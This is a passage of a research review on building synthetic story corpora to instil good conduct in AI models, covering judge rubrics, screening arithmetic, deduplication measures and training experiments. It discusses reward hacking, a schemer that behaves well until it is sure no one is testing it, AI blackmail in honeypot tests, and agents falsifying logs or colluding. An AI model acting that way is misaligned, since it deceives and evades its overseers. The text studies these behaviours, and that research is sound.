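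The AI enters the correct weight of the catch, but a successor trained on that scene could learn to check for cameras. Nearly every token in the passage about the signature describes how to rob the old man, and only the last four words contain the right choice. Training makes the successor better at predicting the tokens about the robbery too.

### Whether condemned misconduct still teaches misconduct

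A stricter builder might reject every story in which an AI does wrong, even if the narrator condemns it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used a similar rule for documents about ChatGPT's character. Its judge rejected any document that reported an actual breach of the constitution, even if the writer called it a failure, but allowed hypothetical breaches and users' requests for one. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues tell the generator never to show a real AI model acting against the constitution, because a successor could learn that this is how it behaves. These rules are precautions, and the experimental evidence for them is mixed.

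Some of it comes from a 2025 study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on one of two synthetic collections. Both discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, and both used the relevant keywords about equally often. In one collection Claude never hacks, and in the other it often does. These are the results for one of the study's most capable models:

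| Measure | Before the documents | Claude never hacks | Claude often hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with reward hacking | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Responses with reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The two collections moved the hacking rate in opposite directions, so the model had learned what the documents claimed about Claude as well as their topic. But both made the model reason more about how to maximise its reward. The researchers attribute this to some of the documents against hacking, which argued that following the user's intent is the best way to get a high reward. Those documents discouraged hacking but still treated high reward as the goal. A story in which an AI is honest because honesty earns the best ratings has the same defect.

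Realistic assistant training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests in a coding task, but some tendencies may have remained hidden. In another experiment, models showed very little reward-seeking after assistant training. When the researchers then rewarded hacking in a simple environment, the models that had trained on the pro-hacking documents became much more reward-seeking than the others.

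Tice and colleagues found that documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, a much smaller change than the drop that documents about well-behaved AI produced. After assistant training, models that had seen the documents about misaligned AI were sometimes slightly better aligned than models that hadn't. The prompts for the documents about well-behaved AI also named the action that the AI declined, so mentioning a temptation evidently didn't stop those documents from reducing misaligned choices.

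Showing the AI resist a strong temptation may even improve the lesson. In one of their chat experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on well-behaved responses placed after an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and they report that this lowered the misalignment rate further.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of condemnation, because they change what the AI does or what surrounds it. A builder could measure this effect by writing the same stories in three versions: one where an AI does wrong and nobody comments, one where the narrator condemns the misdeed, and one without the misdeed. Training a small model on each version would show whether condemnation makes the misdeed harmless.

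For now, it seems reasonable to let the AI consider a misdeed and reject it, provided that the story gives more space to the reasons than to the method. Stories in which an AI does wrong are riskier. Irony is probably a poor safeguard. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studied how models absorb false facts from synthetic documents, reports that a document's apparent credibility had little effect on learning, while consistency between documents mattered more. If the same is true of conduct, an obviously foolish narrator who praises a deception may teach it almost as well as a sensible narrator would.

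### The schemer nobody has exposed

Some critics object that even a faultless story is ambiguous. An AI that behaves well throughout could be honest, or it could be a schemer waiting until it can safely pursue other goals. If both would act identically in every scene, the stories give a model no evidence for one explanation over the other. A model that initially treats the schemer as one third as likely as the honest AI would still do so after a million such stories.

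One reply is that writers who give a character a secret plan nearly always reveal it before the end, so a story that ends without a betrayal is more likely to be about an honest AI. A base model has trained on enough novels to have learned this pattern.

Another reply is that a schemer is unlikely to pass up many opportunities to betray people. If it had a 5% probability of taking each one, it would pass up 50 in a row only 7.7% of the time (0.95^50). A story in which the AI passes up 50 such opportunities would therefore reduce the ratio from 1:3 to about 1:39. This is a reason to include some stories set years or centuries after the AI's release, when nobody tests it any longer and it has had many opportunities to take control.

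Critics answer that a patient schemer acts only when it is certain that it isn't being tested. Its probability of betrayal in any scene the builder can imagine may be close to zero, in which case the ratio hardly changes. Builders also can't write some situations, such as one in which the AI hears a truly convincing argument against its training. Defenders respond that waiting is dangerous for a schemer, because methods for inspecting models improve and another AI may act first. That makes endless patience less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a schemer that waits longer than the stories last.

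The narrator can help by giving the AI's reasons. In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, the later examples fitted both loyalty to the charter and a desire for profit. About nine times in ten, models followed whichever motive their earlier documents had described. Stating a motive in documents can therefore determine which one a model follows when the examples fit both, but a few conflicting examples undid the preference, whichever motive it favoured.

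Screening can't fully answer the objection, but it can find the stories most open to it. The judge can check whether the AI could have gained from misbehaving at little risk, and whether the narration gives a reason for refraining that a schemer wouldn't share.

### A rubric with separate questions

A rubric turns the constitution into questions that a judge can answer about one story. It helps to ask separately about the act, the motive, the outcome and the narrator's verdict, because under a single score, a warm ending can offset a lie in the middle.

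| Question | Answer that should stop the story |
|---|---|
| What did the AI do? | It deceived someone, took power nobody gave it, or carried out an abusive order |
| Why did it do it? | The only reasons are fear of discovery or hope of reward |
| What happened as a result? | A breach brought a benefit, and nobody questioned the breach |
| How does the narrator judge it? | The praise or blame doesn't fit the act |
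| Which option gets the most detail? | The misdeed has a method and a mood, and the choice has one sentence |

The judge should quote a passage for each answer. A program can then compare the answers and find contradictions, such as a deception that the narrator calls honest. The builder can answer the first question from a bare list of events, so that the praise doesn't influence the judgement of the act. For the story about the storm, the list would include the false statement the AI made to the passengers but not the toasts.

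Khursheed and colleagues kept such questions narrow. Their judge received a single document, along with the whole constitution and one claim about the model's character. It had to reason briefly, then give separate verdicts on whether the document really showed that trait and whether everything the document attributed to the model agreed with the constitution. They instructed the judge to ignore prose quality and to assess the model's conduct, not the writer's opinion of it, so criticism of the model could stay.

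Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used scores to screen a corpus that was mostly stories. Claude Opus 5 rated each story from 0 to 10 for consistency with Anthropic's constitution and for quality, and flagged placeholder text, named AI products and factual claims about the real world. They read a pilot sample themselves before setting the minimum at 8 on both scales, and kept 16,321 of 18,000 drafts. In tests, small add-ons trained on the whole corpus almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information by one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. This suggests that a corpus screened this way can work, but it doesn't show how much the screening contributed.

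A general measure of quality is a poor substitute for a rubric. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered their honeypot transcripts, the preference model gave worse results than a judge prompted to check that the assistant hadn't misbehaved. The prompted judge was limited too, because it checked only for the act itself, and training on the transcripts it passed reduced misconduct only modestly.

### What one judge misses

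Suppose a builder has 1,000,000 stories and 2% of them are bad. The judge catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

- Of the 20,000 bad stories, the judge rejects 18,000 and keeps 2,000.
- Of the 980,000 good stories, it rejects 49,000 and keeps 931,000.
- The screened corpus has 933,000 stories, of which 0.21% are bad.

The screen has cut the share of bad stories by nearly 90%, but 73% of the stories it rejected were good.

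The remaining 2,000 stories will probably do little harm if their faults are scattered, because the other stories contradict each fault many times over. But if they all share one fault, they could teach it to the model, since together they are a sixth the size of Anthropic's later story set. In *Story Imprinting*, 100 bad scenes among 6,000 were enough to teach a model to give harmful advice to rude users.

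*Social Priors* (2026) also suggests that small amounts can matter. When 1% of the training text was documents describing people as antisocial and the rest was web pages, the model's endorsement of the world those documents described reached 64.4%, compared with 13.3% after training on web pages alone. But 1% is almost five times the share left here, and ordinary web pages contradict those documents less directly than good stories would contradict a bad one.

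### Using several judges

More judges can reduce both kinds of error. This table assumes that each judge has the error rates above and that the judges' mistakes are independent.

| Rule for rejecting a story | Bad stories kept | Good stories rejected | Bad share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge rejects it | 2,000 | 49,000 | 0.21% |
| Either of two judges rejects it | 200 | 95,550 | 0.02% |
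| Both of two judges reject it | 3,800 | 2,450 | 0.39% |
| At least two of three judges reject it | 560 | 7,105 | 0.06% |

A majority of three looks best overall, but real judges make some of the same mistakes. If all three miss the same 1,000 stories in which the AI behaves only because somebody is watching, those stories stay in the corpus under every rule in the table. Judges should therefore come from different model families, which also helps offset their tendency to favour their own family's writing. Adding more judges won't reveal a trait that leaves no readable sign in the text.

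*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes running judges from several companies on the same conversations and using their disagreements to find ambiguous or incomplete rules. For example, three judges might split over a harbour AI that admits its mistake to the clerk before it tells the harbourmaster. The builder should then decide what the constitution requires and rewrite the judges' question, because otherwise similar stories will get different verdicts.

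A high rate of agreement between judges can be misleading when most stories pass. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used a judge model to screen 4,413 records of AI agents at work, and 2,871 passed. On a random sample of 100, a judge from another company reached the same overall decision 91% of the time. If each judge passes 65% of the records, chance alone would produce about 55% agreement, so 91% is a good result. In the corpus of a million stories, each judge passes 93.3%. Two judges that rejected stories at random at that rate would agree 87.5% of the time, so 91% agreement would mean very little.

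### What people should read

Finding no bad stories in a small random sample of the screened corpus is only weak evidence that the corpus is clean. When 0.21% of the stories are bad, a reader who checks 300 has a 53% chance of finding none. The reader would have to check about 1,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Planted stories test the judge more efficiently. The builder writes 100 stories with each of the six faults, mixes them into the pile, and counts how many the judge catches. An average of 90% could hide a large gap between faults. For example, the judge might catch 99 of the stories with lies but only 60 of those with good behaviour under surveillance. The planted stories should be as well written as the rest, or the judge may catch them for their poor writing instead of their faults.

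People should also read a few hundred rejected stories, because that is the only way to find out what the screen removes. At the error rates above, about 146 of every 200 rejected stories would be good ones.

### Why the hard stories disappear

The 49,000 good stories that the judge rejects probably include a disproportionate number about difficult choices or moments of doubt. A story about an AI that returns a lost wallet gives the judge no reason to object, but an AI that must choose between a patient's privacy and a nurse's safety will break some principle at least slightly, and the story has to mention deception, threats or disobedience to explain the choice. A cautious judge would also mark down honest hesitation, such as the harbour AI's admission that it thought about changing the register.

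Suppose 10% of the good stories are morally hard, and the judge wrongly rejects 41% of those but only 1% of the easy ones. It then rejects 40,180 hard stories and 8,820 easy ones, the same total of 49,000. Hard stories fall from 10% to 6.2% of the good stories, even though the overall error rate is still 5%.

Lowet and Kurzeja saw a related loss before scoring began. Claude refused to draft about 10% of the prompts for their corpus on the constitution, against 3% for a comparison corpus about careful practical work. It also refused a few story ideas, including one that weighed the pros and cons of a pathogen, and the researchers gave these to an older Claude model. A builder who skips refusals will lose this kind of story at the drafting stage as well as at the screen.

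The grid of situations makes this loss visible. If the judge rejects 4% of stories overall but 35% of those about conflicting duties, a person should read some of the rejects from those cells. The rubric is often at fault, and telling the judge that the constitution leaves room for difficult cases can help. Kutasov and colleagues include such a reminder in their rewriting prompt, warning that refusing to engage with an ambiguous situation is often the worse choice.

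Letting the judge answer "unsure" also saves hard stories, provided that a person or a different judge reads them. If a story has a real but small fault, the builder can send it back for one targeted correction instead of throwing it away. To fix the story about the catch, the builder only needs to remove the camera and change the reason for entering the true weight, for example to the fact that the crew's pay depends on it.

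## Measuring variety and removing near-duplicates

A judge that reads stories one at a time can pass every story even if the corpus has only a handful of plots. The harbour story and the railway signal box story share a plot, but each is acceptable alone. To find the repetition, a builder has to compare stories with one another. Two stories can share wording, general meaning or plot, and a measure that detects one of these may miss the others.

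### Variety of wording

The simplest measure is the number of distinct n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, divided by the total number of n-grams. "The boat left and the boat came back" contains seven two-word runs. "The boat" occurs twice, so six runs are distinct and the score is 0.86. The score falls as a corpus grows, because common phrases recur, so scores are comparable only between samples of the same length.

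The compression ratio is a text's original size divided by its compressed size. If ten megabytes of stories shrink to 2.5, the ratio is 4. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. But gzip looks back only about 32 kilobytes, or roughly three stories of 2,000 words, so the builder needs a program that searches further back.

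Both measures need almost no compute and pick up stock phrases such as "took a deep breath", but they can't detect when two stories describe the same events in different words.

### Variety of meaning

*BARE*, by Zhu and colleagues, compares lists of numbers called embeddings. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction, and about 0 if they have nothing in common.

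The average similarity over all pairs is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show how the stories group together. Suppose a set of 100 consists of two unrelated stories, each copied 50 times. About half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest have a similarity of 0, so the average is about 0.5. A set of 100 different stories in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 would have the same average, even though it is far more varied.

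The Vendi score, which Geng and colleagues used in *Gacha Decoding*, separates these cases. The builder puts the similarities of *n* stories into a square table, divides every entry by *n*, and has a program calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers add up to 1, and they are more even when the stories have less in common. The score is:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose the harbour story and the signal-box story have a similarity of 0.8, and neither resembles a third story about a novelist. The eigenvalues are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, which give a score of 2.35, so the set has slightly more variety than two unrelated stories. Three unrelated stories would score 3, and three copies of one story would score 1. In the example of 100 stories, the copied set scores 2, and the set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 scores about 19.

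The score is only as accurate as the similarities used to compute it. An embedding of a whole story reflects its setting and tone as well as its events, so two harbour stories with different plots can have more similar embeddings than the harbour and signal-box stories, which have the same plot.

### Variety of plot

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka and collected 100 continuations. In the story, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's endings resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

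The researchers also tested how well different measures detect repeated plot. Four people compared 20 pairs of short plot segments and decided whether the same thing happened in both. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the pairs matched the people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Repeated strings | 0.07 |
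| N-gram diversity | Distinct runs of words | 0.23 |
| Self-BLEU | Overlapping runs of words | 0.33 |
| Homogenization score | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.46 |
| Embedding similarity | General meaning | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, asked whether the plot recurs | Events | 0.85 |

Twenty pairs are too few to rank the methods in the middle of this table, and the four people agreed only fairly well with each other. Even so, the gap between GPT-4 and the measures of wording is large enough to matter.

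Xu and colleagues built their Sui Generis score on that kind of judgement. They cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. After each segment, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checked whether each one contained anything like the segments that really followed. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of continuations starting after segment *j* that contain the events of segment *i*, the score of segment *i* is:

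SGᵢ = −(Σ 0.9ʲ log *p*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ 0.9ʲ), with *j* running from 1 to *i* − 1

A high score means the model rarely produces those events. The weights 0.9ʲ shrink as *j* grows, so an event counts as more predictable if the model produces it from a short opening.

Suppose the AI confesses in the third segment of the harbour story. If a confession appears in 16 of the 20 continuations generated from the end of the first segment, and in 18 of the 20 generated from the end of the second, the score is 0.17. Now suppose the harbourmaster refuses to believe the AI in the third segment instead. If that appears in only one of the first 20 continuations and two of the second 20, the score is 2.67.

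The researchers scored 100 human stories and plot summaries, along with versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. The human-written segments scored significantly higher. Paraphrasing ten human stories lowered their scores by only 4%, so the measure seems to depend more on events than on wording. Scoring Llama's stories against continuations by GPT-4 instead of Llama raised their scores by only 0.6 and 1.6 points on the two datasets, while the gap between Llama and human writers was more than 6 points. Mixing generators may therefore add more variety in names and phrases than in plot.

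The method is too expensive to use on a whole corpus. A 500-word story took 910 requests to a model and cost about $7 in 2025. By the same formula, a 2,000-word story would take 15,640 requests.

### Which of two stories is closer?

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, by Thennal D K and Hans Ole Hatzel, uses a simpler comparison. A judge reads a reference story and two others, and decides which of the two is closer to it in narrative. The researchers took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. They used only pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, to make copying unlikely. Ten models then wrote two stories for every prompt.

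People judged 100 of these triplets, and two independent judges agreed 86% of the time. When the reference came from one model and the choice was between a human story and a story by another model, they chose the other model's story 91% of the time.

For the full set of 53,240 triplets, GPT-5 summarized each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared embeddings of the summaries to choose the candidate closer to the reference. Its choices matched people's 82% of the time. A model's story was closer to a human story than to another model's in only 9% to 17% of comparisons. When one candidate came from the same source as the reference, it was the closer one in 80% to 90% of cases for most of the models, but in only 30.8% for human writers, whose stories were usually closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal and Hatzel interpret this as large models converging on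 an average narrative that resembles many human stories but lacks their range.

They also tested two common remedies. In the first, models took turns writing stories. Each prompt included all the earlier stories and an instruction to write something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but overall variety improved little. In the second, they varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of a small Olmo model. Only the version with supervised fine-tuning alone changed appreciably. Its self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, but its stories were still rarely closer to human ones.

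Springer and colleagues found more variety when they asked for several stories in one session, but some of their labels, such as the location, can change while the plot stays the same. Neither remedy was a test of seeding, because every model received the same 44 prompts. The results are a reason to vary the situation in the prompt instead of asking the generator for different stories.

Similar repetition appears in Chinese. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the work of Vladimir Propp, a Russian scholar who reduced about a hundred folktales to 31 recurring events, or "functions". It identifies 34 functions in 100 popular web novels, including the hero's memory loss and the sudden gift of a special power. Three models each continued the same passages five times. Three of the five continuations by Doubao, a Chinese model, had the same sequence of seven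 functions, and the other two differed from it in one place.

That small case study compares the models only with each other. Its results are also a reason for caution about using a judge to label plots automatically. When Ma and colleagues asked models to identify the functions in two short passages, the best model got 36% right. A judge may do better when asked whether two stories have the same events than when choosing from a long list of technical categories.

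### Finding copied wording with MinHash

A corpus of 12,000 stories has about 72 million pairs, and a million stories have 500 billion. MinHash with banding finds the pairs that share much of their text without comparing every pair.

1. A program splits each story into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two stories is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together.
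2. A hash function gives every shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle. The program keeps the smallest number from each story. The smallest number across both stories is equally likely to belong to any of their shingles, and it is the smallest in each story only if they share that shingle. So the two kept numbers match with probability *s*.
3. The program repeats this with 100 different hash functions, which gives each story a signature of 100 numbers.
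4. It cuts each signature into 20 bands of 5 numbers. Stories that agree on all five numbers in a band go into the same bucket.
5. It flags any two stories that share a bucket, calculates their actual similarity and removes one if the figure is above a threshold.

All five numbers in a band match with probability *s*⁵. The chance that at least one of the 20 bands matches is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰.

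| Similarity of the two stories | Chance of flagging the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The builder can move the steep part of this curve by changing the number and size of the bands. Longer bands flag fewer unrelated pairs but miss more real copies.

Small changes in wording lower the similarity quickly, because each word belongs to five shingles. If a rewriter replaces one word in ten at random, each run of five words has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying unchanged. The similarity between the original and the rewritten story is then about 0.42, and the chance of flagging the pair is 23%.

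Comparing five-word runs almost never catches two stories that tell the same plot in different words. Suppose the harbour and signal-box stories have 2,000 words each and share 40 five-word runs, such as "it was the first time". Their similarity is about 0.01, and the chance of flagging them is around two in a billion.

### Finding repeated plots

Embeddings can find some of these pairs. A program looks up the nearest neighbours of each story and marks those above a chosen similarity. This works well for light paraphrases, but nearly all the stories in a corpus about AI systems that act with integrity have a similar subject, so a threshold that suits general web text might mark half of them.

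The program can remove much of this distraction by embedding a bare list of events, like those in the seed test, instead of the whole story. The harbour and signal-box stories then have nearly the same outline. For each of 12,000 stories, the program can find the ten with the nearest outlines, and a judge model can compare the original story with each of them. That takes at most 120,000 comparisons, instead of the 72 million needed to compare every pair.

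Thennal and Hatzel's agreement figures suggest that this is workable. Comparing embedded summaries matched people's choices about as often as GPT-5 did when it read the stories (82% and 81%). When GPT-5 reported the highest confidence, its agreement with people rose to 92.8%, so a builder could remove stories automatically only in those cases and read the others. But Thennal and Hatzel asked which of two stories was closer to a third, and the closer one may still be very different from it, so their results don't show how similar two plots must be before one is redundant.

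### Thresholds and which copy to keep

A builder can set the similarity threshold by reading pairs of stories. For instance, they can read 50 pairs with similarities between 0.4 and 0.5, another 50 between 0.5 and 0.6, and so on, and judge for each pair whether the corpus would lose anything without one of the two stories. They can then set the threshold at the similarity above which the corpus would almost never lose anything.

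Stories that share a plot should be filtered less strictly than stories with copied text. A successor model may need to see an AI admit a mistake in a harbour, a hospital and a bank before it learns to admit mistakes in any job. A cap on the number of stories per plot, perhaps five in different deployments, makes more sense than keeping only one.

Near-duplicates can also form chains, where story A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. If a program groups all linked stories and keeps only one, it can delete dozens of different stories from a long chain. It is safer to remove a story only if it closely resembles one that stays in the corpus.

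Many programs keep the first copy in the file, which may be the worst. Keeping the copy with the highest score from the judge is better, but if the judge marks down hesitation, this method will keep the blandest one. Among copies that pass the screen, the builder can prefer one from a grid cell with few stories, or one that keeps the tempter's argument and the AI's doubt. The choice should come after screening, because otherwise the program might discard a good copy and keep one that the judge later rejects.

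Removing near-duplicates can also nearly eliminate a rare theme. Suppose 60 of 6,060 stories are about an AI that reports another AI's misconduct, and the generator wrote them all in the same stock phrases. The program keeps only one of them, but it keeps 5,400 of the other 6,000 because their wording is more varied. The rare theme falls from 1% of the corpus to 0.02%, even though the corpus is now more varied by measures of wording.

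To avoid leaving too few stories in any cell, the builder can set a minimum for each one and count its stories before and after removal. If a cell falls below its minimum, the generator should write new stories for it from different seeds. Until those exist, several clumsy stories about a rare theme are probably more useful than one.

### Does variety help training?

Baines and colleagues note that projects using synthetic documents emphasise diversity, while broader work on training data also emphasises deduplication. There is more evidence that builders use these practices than that the practices change how a model behaves.

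Anthropic attributes some of its progress to diversity, citing an experiment in which Kutasov and colleagues added unneeded tools and varied opening instructions to training chats. This changed the context around the harmful requests but not the requests themselves, so it provides little evidence about how many plots a story corpus needs.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh covered many concepts in their documents about animals but deliberately kept the vocabulary narrow, to repeat the central associations as often as possible. The documents worked, but more varied wording might have worked as well.

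### The benevolent-being experiment

Hyperstition AI's 40,000 stories about angel-like beings challenge the case for variety more directly. Aaron Silverbook tentatively reported that the stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. He compared this to young children's apparent preference for very simple, repetitive plots and suggested trying training text like that next.

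Geodesic Research ran the experiment, and its published account differs from his. Tice and colleagues added 28,872 of the stories to midtraining and told the base model in the prompt that it was one of these beings. The model chose misaligned actions less often than an ordinary model trained without the stories. But the scenario documents worked substantially better, and the researchers call the results of story-based training negative.

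Those scenario documents are about AI systems, not benevolent beings. The published experiment therefore didn't compare stories about the beings with dense statements about them. Tice and colleagues say such a comparison would be useful, so Silverbook may have had unpublished results in mind.

Even the small benefit of the stories is uncertain. The researchers had removed most text about AI from the training data of the models in this comparison, but not from the ordinary model's. Filtering alone lowered misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%, so a fairer baseline would be a filtered model without the stories. With filtering and scenario documents in midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices was 2.3%.

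Tice and colleagues suspect that the scenario documents did better because they were closer to the test questions, because the stories were more diluted, or both. In the discussion of their December 2025 post, a commenter favoured the first reason. One of the researchers favoured the second, estimating that the stories contain "maybe 1/20th" as much direct description of how the beings should behave. If that estimate applies per token, the stories' 346 million tokens contain about as much direct description as 17 million tokens of scenario documents, whereas midtraining included about 500 million tokens of scenario documents.

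Dilution is probably not the whole explanation, since Anthropic saw an effect from only 14 million tokens of stories, though in different models. The scenario documents may also have been more repetitive than necessary. The base models reached roughly their final misalignment rates early in midtraining, which Tice and colleagues take as some evidence that much less data would have been enough.

Four new corpora could separate the effect of density from the effect of closeness to the tests. All four would describe the same being, come from the same generators and have the same number of tokens.

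| Form | Situations far from the test questions | Situations close to the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Long stories | Corpus A | Corpus B |
| Short, dense documents | Corpus C | Corpus D |

If density explains the result, C should beat A and D should beat B. If closeness explains it, B should beat A and D should beat C. Both could contribute, and the sizes of the gaps would show which matters more.

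This still wouldn't settle the dispute about repetition, because dense documents can be varied too. To settle it, the builder needs two versions of corpus C with 10,000 documents each. One version covers 100 situations with 100 documents each, and the other covers 10,000 situations with one document each. Both state the being's principles equally often. If the model trained on 100 situations behaves better in situations that neither version contains, Silverbook's suspicion is right. Until somebody runs this test, a reasonable compromise is to state the AI's reasons plainly in every story and vary the events around them.

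## Testing a corpus by training on it

A corpus can pass every check on its plots, prose and variety and still fail to change a model's behavior. To find out whether the corpus works, the builder has to train one model with it and a matching model without it. Geodesic Research, Anthropic and OpenAI have each run large tests of this kind, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

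### What a fair test keeps the same

Suppose a builder adds 12,000 stories to a model's training, and the model behaves better than last year's version. The improvement may come from the stories, or from a newer base model, extra training or better example conversations. To rule out these other causes, the builder can compare matched models, which start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and differ only in the added text.

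Both models should train on the same number of tokens, so if one gets 30 million tokens of stories, the other gets 30 million tokens of ordinary text. Both then need identical assistant training, because a large difference between two base models can shrink or reverse by the time they are finished assistants. The builder should measure behavior in scenarios unlike the stories. The builder should also train each version more than once, because two runs on the same data can give different results when the data comes in a different order.

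### Models trained from scratch

Tice and colleagues pretrained their models from scratch, at a cost of about $35,000 each, which gave them unusual control over the models. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text, and all the models went through the same assistant training. To measure conduct, the researchers told each model it was an AI and asked every two-option question in four wordings, with the options in both orders.

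The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The documents covered the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

| Added documents | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Finished assistant, article questions | Finished assistant, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Aligned AI, throughout training | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
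| Aligned AI, in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned AI, in a short final stage only | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout training | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned AI, in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI, in a short final stage only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

A model that picked at random would make misaligned choices 50% of the time, so the untreated base model was close to chance. Some of the fall to 9% may therefore have come from the model better understanding what such questions are about. But the documents clearly affected which option the models preferred, since training on documents about misaligned AI raised the rate to as high as 74%.

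Assistant training lowered the untreated model's rate and slightly raised the rate of the model trained with aligned documents throughout, narrowing the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 22. Tice and colleagues think this happened because their safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while their questions concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The gap persisted after another 728 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

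Ordinary training can also produce low rates on these questions. Two public models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, had rates of 17% and 15% on the article questions without training on the synthetic documents. Both are much better at school maths than the models in the experiment. The documents may make less difference to a model with more thorough training of every kind.

Training on the documents slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. It also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, a known danger in which narrow bad training spreads to unrelated conduct. When the researchers trained the finished assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all of them became broadly misaligned, regardless of which documents they had been trained on.

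The study has no repeat runs, because each would have cost another $35,000. It also doesn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems correctly. Most large developers now use this training. And since the corpus also included forms other than fiction, the 9% doesn't measure the effect of stories alone.

### Stories added to Claude's base models

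The most direct evidence about stories comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows the constitution, and then on a generic set of chats. They trained a comparison model on only the chats. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less on honeypots, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or sabotage. Both base models used in these experiments predate Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so their training data can't have included it.

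The comparison model trained on less text because nothing replaced the stories it didn't see. The difference between the two models therefore combines the effects of extra training, fiction, AI as a subject, and the good conduct the stories depict.

Adding the later set of about 12,000 stories to the documents about Claude and the constitution reduced blackmail and other misconduct on the honeypots by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. For example, a rate of 30% would have fallen to between 10% and 23%. This comparison is more informative because both models trained on synthetic documents about good AI. But the stories also added about 30 million tokens, so more documents of any kind might have had the same effect.

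In the best-known result, training on a larger mixture of constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also describe a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, that lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from the stories. Larger corpora gave lower rates, up to about 350 million tokens, but the smaller corpora weren't random samples of the larger ones, so content changed along with size.

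The researchers then tested whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic training, and the other three were trained on constitution documents and then on different sets of conversations. All four went through the same reinforcement learning, and the models trained on the documents kept their advantage.

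The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was the kind most likely to preserve the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating. None of the four versions was trained on stories alone, so the experiment gives more support for lasting effects from constitution documents than from fiction.

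Critics also dispute Anthropic's explanation for the original blackmail, which is that Claude fell back on expectations learned largely from science fiction. Stories about well-behaved AI could reduce blackmail even if the habit came from thrillers about human blackmailers, or from a test scenario so contrived that blackmail seems the obvious next scene. The researchers can reply that Claude behaved worse under another name, and that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning even in the model trained without the documents. Those results suggest that the misconduct didn't come from later training, but they don't show which part of the pretraining text taught it.

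### The same documents in a more capable model

OpenAI tested whether the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote would work in a more capable model with modern reasoning training. It made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one on about 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. It then trained all three on maths, coding and question answering, but not on safety, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

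On the two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on aligned documents scoring best and the one trained on misaligned documents scoring worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study. All three models scored much better than that study's models, which left less room for improvement.

The order did not hold across seven chat tests, which included deception in real conversations and willingness to remove safety checks. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of them. Training on misaligned documents gave a better result on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, and training on aligned documents gave a better result on blackmail.

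In the agent tests, the models worked with tools or faced coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The model trained with aligned documents did best on two of these tests, which involved colluding with another AI and falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved checking a long document. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

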